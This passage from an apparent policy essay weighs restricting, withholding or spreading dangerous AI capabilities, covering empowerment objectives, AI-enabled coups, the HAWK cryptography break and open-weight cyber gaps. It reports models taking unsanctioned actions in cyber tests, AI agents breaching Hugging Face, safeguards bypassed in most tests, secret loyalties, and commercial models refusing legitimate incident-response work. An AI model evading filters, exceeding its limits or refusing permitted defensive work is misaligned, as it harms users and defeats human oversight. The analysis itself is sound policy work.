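Today's filters already face people who deliberately search for gaps. If these filters can withstand skilled attackers, they might also withstand an empowerment maximizer. This is a good reason to expect some limits to hold, especially if the filter is a separate program that the system can't change. But a human attacker has limited time and has to notice an opportunity. An empowerment maximizer would search for gaps for every user, including the many who never wanted a weapon, and would get better at searching as it became more capable.

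Tests of current models give some indirect evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, with the developers' filters turned off. The models were pursuing an assigned cybersecurity task, not empowerment, but the results show that a system can cross its limits while pursuing a goal even when nobody is trying to misuse it.

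A system that counted everyone's power would have much less reason to evade a rule. For an engineered virus that could kill a million people, Heitzig and Potham's score already favors refusing almost every user, so the system would seldom gain by evading a rule against such weapons. It would have more to gain when a harm reduces each victim's power only slightly. Suppose the user and the victims have 3 bits of power each, a reliable hacking tool adds 0.17 bits to the user's power, and each break-in reduces its victim's power by 0.01 bits. With ξ at 1, the score favors supplying the tool even if the user is certain to attack as many as 15 people. A rule against hacking would then forbid something that the objective rewards, so the system would have a reason to look for exceptions.

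Removing knowledge from the training data leaves no rule to evade. But an empowerment maximizer would gain by recovering that knowledge, for example by searching for it or working it out through experiments with the user.

A pause on release is harder to get around because people make the decision outside the system. As long as the developer keeps control of the model, users cannot gain access to it through a clever reading of the rules. But the pause withholds the model from everyone, including people who would have used it to cure diseases or defend their own networks.

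## Does withholding dangerous capability create dangers of its own?

Withholding a dangerous capability can create dangers of its own, because the capability still exists. The people who withhold it can use it themselves, while others who need it for protection may not have it. Outsiders may also get something similar a few months later.

The danger of withholding a capability depends on the capability. A company gains little power by refusing to tell anyone how to make a plague, but one that keeps the world's best hacking model to itself could use it to read its rivals' messages or shut down a government's computers.

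### Who keeps the capability?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group take over a country. Until now, seizing power has required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy the parliament and officials have to keep working for the new rulers, and any of them can refuse. If a coup needs 20 officers and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 do is about 1%. If AI systems that always obeyed could do the officers' work, that obstacle would disappear.

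Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, military planning or weapons design. Withholding a model contributes directly to this last danger, since a model too dangerous to release usually gives its owner an advantage.

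Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize power is probably a more serious worry than its use by individuals and small groups to cause destruction. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse when the orders are cruel enough. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest risk, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. These companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have the models, the data centers and daily contact with millions of users.

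Spreading powerful AI widely could reduce the risk of a coup but increase the risk of an engineered plague. Suppose that a single holder of a powerful system has a 10% chance of seizing power, and that this chance falls in proportion to the number of independent holders, because they can stop one another. Suppose each holder also has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With one holder, the total risk is about 10%. With a million holders, a catastrophe is almost certain. With 100 holders, each risk is about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the safest number of holders may be somewhere between the extremes. If each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe were one in 1,000, the safest number would be about ten, and the total risk would be about 2%.

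Open access protects against a coup less than it first appears to, because giving everyone the same model wouldn't give everyone the same power. A government with large data centers could run millions of copies, while most people could run very few. Amodei argues that defending against such a government would take comparably powerful AI. He also warns that whoever leads in AI may pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

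Other remedies limit what the holder of a dangerous capability can do without giving that capability to everyone. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, setting rules that forbid the systems to help with coups, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent parties. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. These remedies seem more promising than general release, provided that outsiders can check what a company does with its own models.

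An assistant that counted only its user's empowerment would have a reason to help with a coup, since full control over a million people's yes-or-no decisions is worth up to a million bits. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate score, which penalizes inequality, would count strongly against helping. If a new capability might let one person reduce the other eight billion to 0 bits, the limit on the chance of that happening is about 1 in 112 billion, the same as for a weapon that could kill them all.

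The result changes if the assistant gives the same capability to everyone. With ξ at 1 and everyone starting at 3 bits, each person's shortfall falls from 1/8 to 1/16, but it rises to 1 if somebody uses the capability to leave everyone with nothing. General release therefore scores better whenever the chance of total ruin is below 1 in 15, or about 7%. A designer worried about dictators might like the first threshold, but almost nobody would accept a chance of ruin just under 1 in 15 in exchange for one more binary choice each.

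### Breaking things in order to protect them

A defender often has to attack a system to find out whether it is safe. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to confirm that a message or website is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed HAWK to resist attacks from future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

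Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The key idea was to use a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK to shorten the search for a secret key. One copy rejected this idea as infeasible, but another made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. The research took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

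HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Someone with bad intentions and a similar model might therefore have found it too, perhaps after banks and governments had adopted HAWK. A rule against helping anyone break signature schemes would have blocked the discovery.

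This is strong evidence that defenders need dangerous capabilities, but weaker evidence for giving them to everyone. Anthropic had not released the model generally, and its own researcher found the flaw and reported it. The case also shows that when a model is withheld, much depends on the company, which here chose what to examine and when to tell people. The blog's author had been able to try another unreleased model but did not have Mythos or $100,000 to spend. Anthropic leaves open how researchers should respond if a model breaks a system that people already use.

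Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. They first sent this material to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

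The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models, including an unreleased one. Withholding that model from the public therefore did not prevent it from doing damage, and safeguards hindered the people cleaning up after the attack. Hugging Face nevertheless says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

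GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face, would help attackers just as readily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

### What can people do with a few months?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, and run it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had come close enough to the best closed models to settle the debate over restricting systems like Mythos. If everybody will soon have the capability, withholding it seems to achieve little.

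In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well at hacking as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That gap is longer than the one in general ability, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put at an average of four months in May. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two earlier open-weight models with closed ones and found a hacking gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

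*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview, announced in April, as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, also has strong abilities of this kind and matched part of that advance. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI had similarly found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

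AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic used it to give trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders must then fix what they find. If they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, about 4,100 of 10,000 are left after four months and 2,100 after seven. If they fix only a twentieth each month, about 7,000 are left after seven months. The value of the delay therefore depends at least as much on how fast defenders fix flaws as on how long the delay lasts.

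Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because it reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the fix, and users don't receive the update immediately. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay cheaply and reliably. Defenders who find thousands of flaws therefore also need to deliver the fixes quickly. Otherwise, their head start in finding flaws may leave people who update slowly worse off than before.

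In biology, Amodei expects less from defense, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment need large numbers of people to act quickly. But even a short delay might be enough time to put some useful measures in place. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu. A government could require those companies to screen their orders, which would make an attack harder regardless of what an AI system explained.

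Uren's conclusion therefore seems too strong. A seven-month delay is valuable if people use the time, and it recurs with each generation of models. While the gap lasts, defenders with access to the best closed models have tools about seven months ahead of anything an attacker can download. Defenders without access don't get this advantage, and it doesn't help against an attacker who also has a closed model.

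Governments could try to lengthen the delay. Amodei wants to deny the Chinese government advanced chips and the tools to make them, because he considers chips the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. But a longer delay also leaves the strongest systems in fewer hands. The delay ends permanently when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use.

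### Early access for trusted defenders

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, which gives defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or a less restricted version of it. Z.ai has also tried this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. The model was open-weight by mid-September, so those partners had a lead of about a month at most.

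Under both programs, the developer decides who counts as a defender. That is reasonable for a company that maintains a web browser or an operating system, because the company's identity is easy to confirm. The decision is harder when the person seeking access is a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a security researcher whose work embarrasses the developer. An approved organization may also employ someone who plans to sell what the model finds. A public agency could decide instead, with published criteria and a right of appeal, but that would give the government influence over who can protect themselves from its spying.

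An assistant whose empowerment objective counted only its user's power could not favor defenders over attackers, because a burglar and a locksmith gain the same power, measured in bits, from learning to open a lock. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate score does better because it includes the people a defender protects.

Suppose a consultant protects 100 customers, everyone has 3 bits of power, and a successful attack would cost a customer 1 bit. A hacking model would add 1 bit to the consultant's power and reduce each customer's risk of an outside attack from 10% to 4%, but the consultant might also use it to attack all the customers. With ξ at 1 and the risks treated as additive, the score favors supplying the model if the chance of the consultant doing so is below about 6.5%. For someone who could attack the same 100 people but protected none of them, the limit would be 0.5%. Protecting people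 therefore raises the limit, even though the score contains no explicit rule favoring defenders.

Every number in that calculation except the bits comes from a forecast. The assistant has to know whether the customers exist, whether the consultant works for them, and how often such consultants betray their clients. A criminal could describe the same customers and send the same requests, so someone still has to check the consultant's identity and contracts. Measuring empowerment doesn't help with that check. If the assistant also averaged over every goal the consultant might have, as Heitzig and Potham propose, it would ignore the evidence that the consultant is trustworthy.

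### Technologies that favor defense

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes choosing which technologies to advance instead of which people may use them. He argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to judge whether information is reliable. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization or democracy. It responds both to the fear of attack and to the fear that restricting technology will concentrate power, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to protect them.

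This approach avoids checking every user. If an air filter makes everyone safer, it doesn't matter who buys one. The people who fund and build technology make the judgment instead, and they can disagree or make mistakes without any one of them deciding for everybody. The judgment is still difficult. A missile shield looks defensive, yet it can let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. The method that exposed HAWK's weakness was useful for defense because Anthropic told the designers, not because the mathematics was inherently defensive.

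Building defenses also doesn't stop anyone from building weapons. Buterin's proposal works best where defenses can reach nearly everyone before an attack, as with software that updates itself. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, as Amodei fears they do in biology, the proposal can supplement restrictions but not replace them.

A measure of empowerment can count a defensive technology as a loss, as it can with fireproofing the neighbor's house. The problem is smallest for protection with everyday benefits. An air filter that prevents ordinary flu leaves people healthier and able to do more, so an assistant might install it even if it expected no attack. But whether it supported a vaccine against a virus that exists only as a weapon would still depend on how likely it thought an attack was.

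A designer could avoid making that forecast by measuring guaranteed power, the power a person would keep if everyone else did their worst. A technology would count as defensive if it raised people's guaranteed power. Fireproofing would count because it protects the owner's options whatever the neighbors intend, but an engineered virus would not. This idea resembles Pettit's view that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill.

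A neighbor with a kitchen knife can already kill almost anyone. If everyone else did as much harm as they could, nearly everybody's guaranteed power would be zero, with or without the vaccine. The measure would work only if its designer limited which attacks it considered, for instance to those that let one person harm a thousand others at once. The vaccine would then count as defensive but a front-door lock would not.
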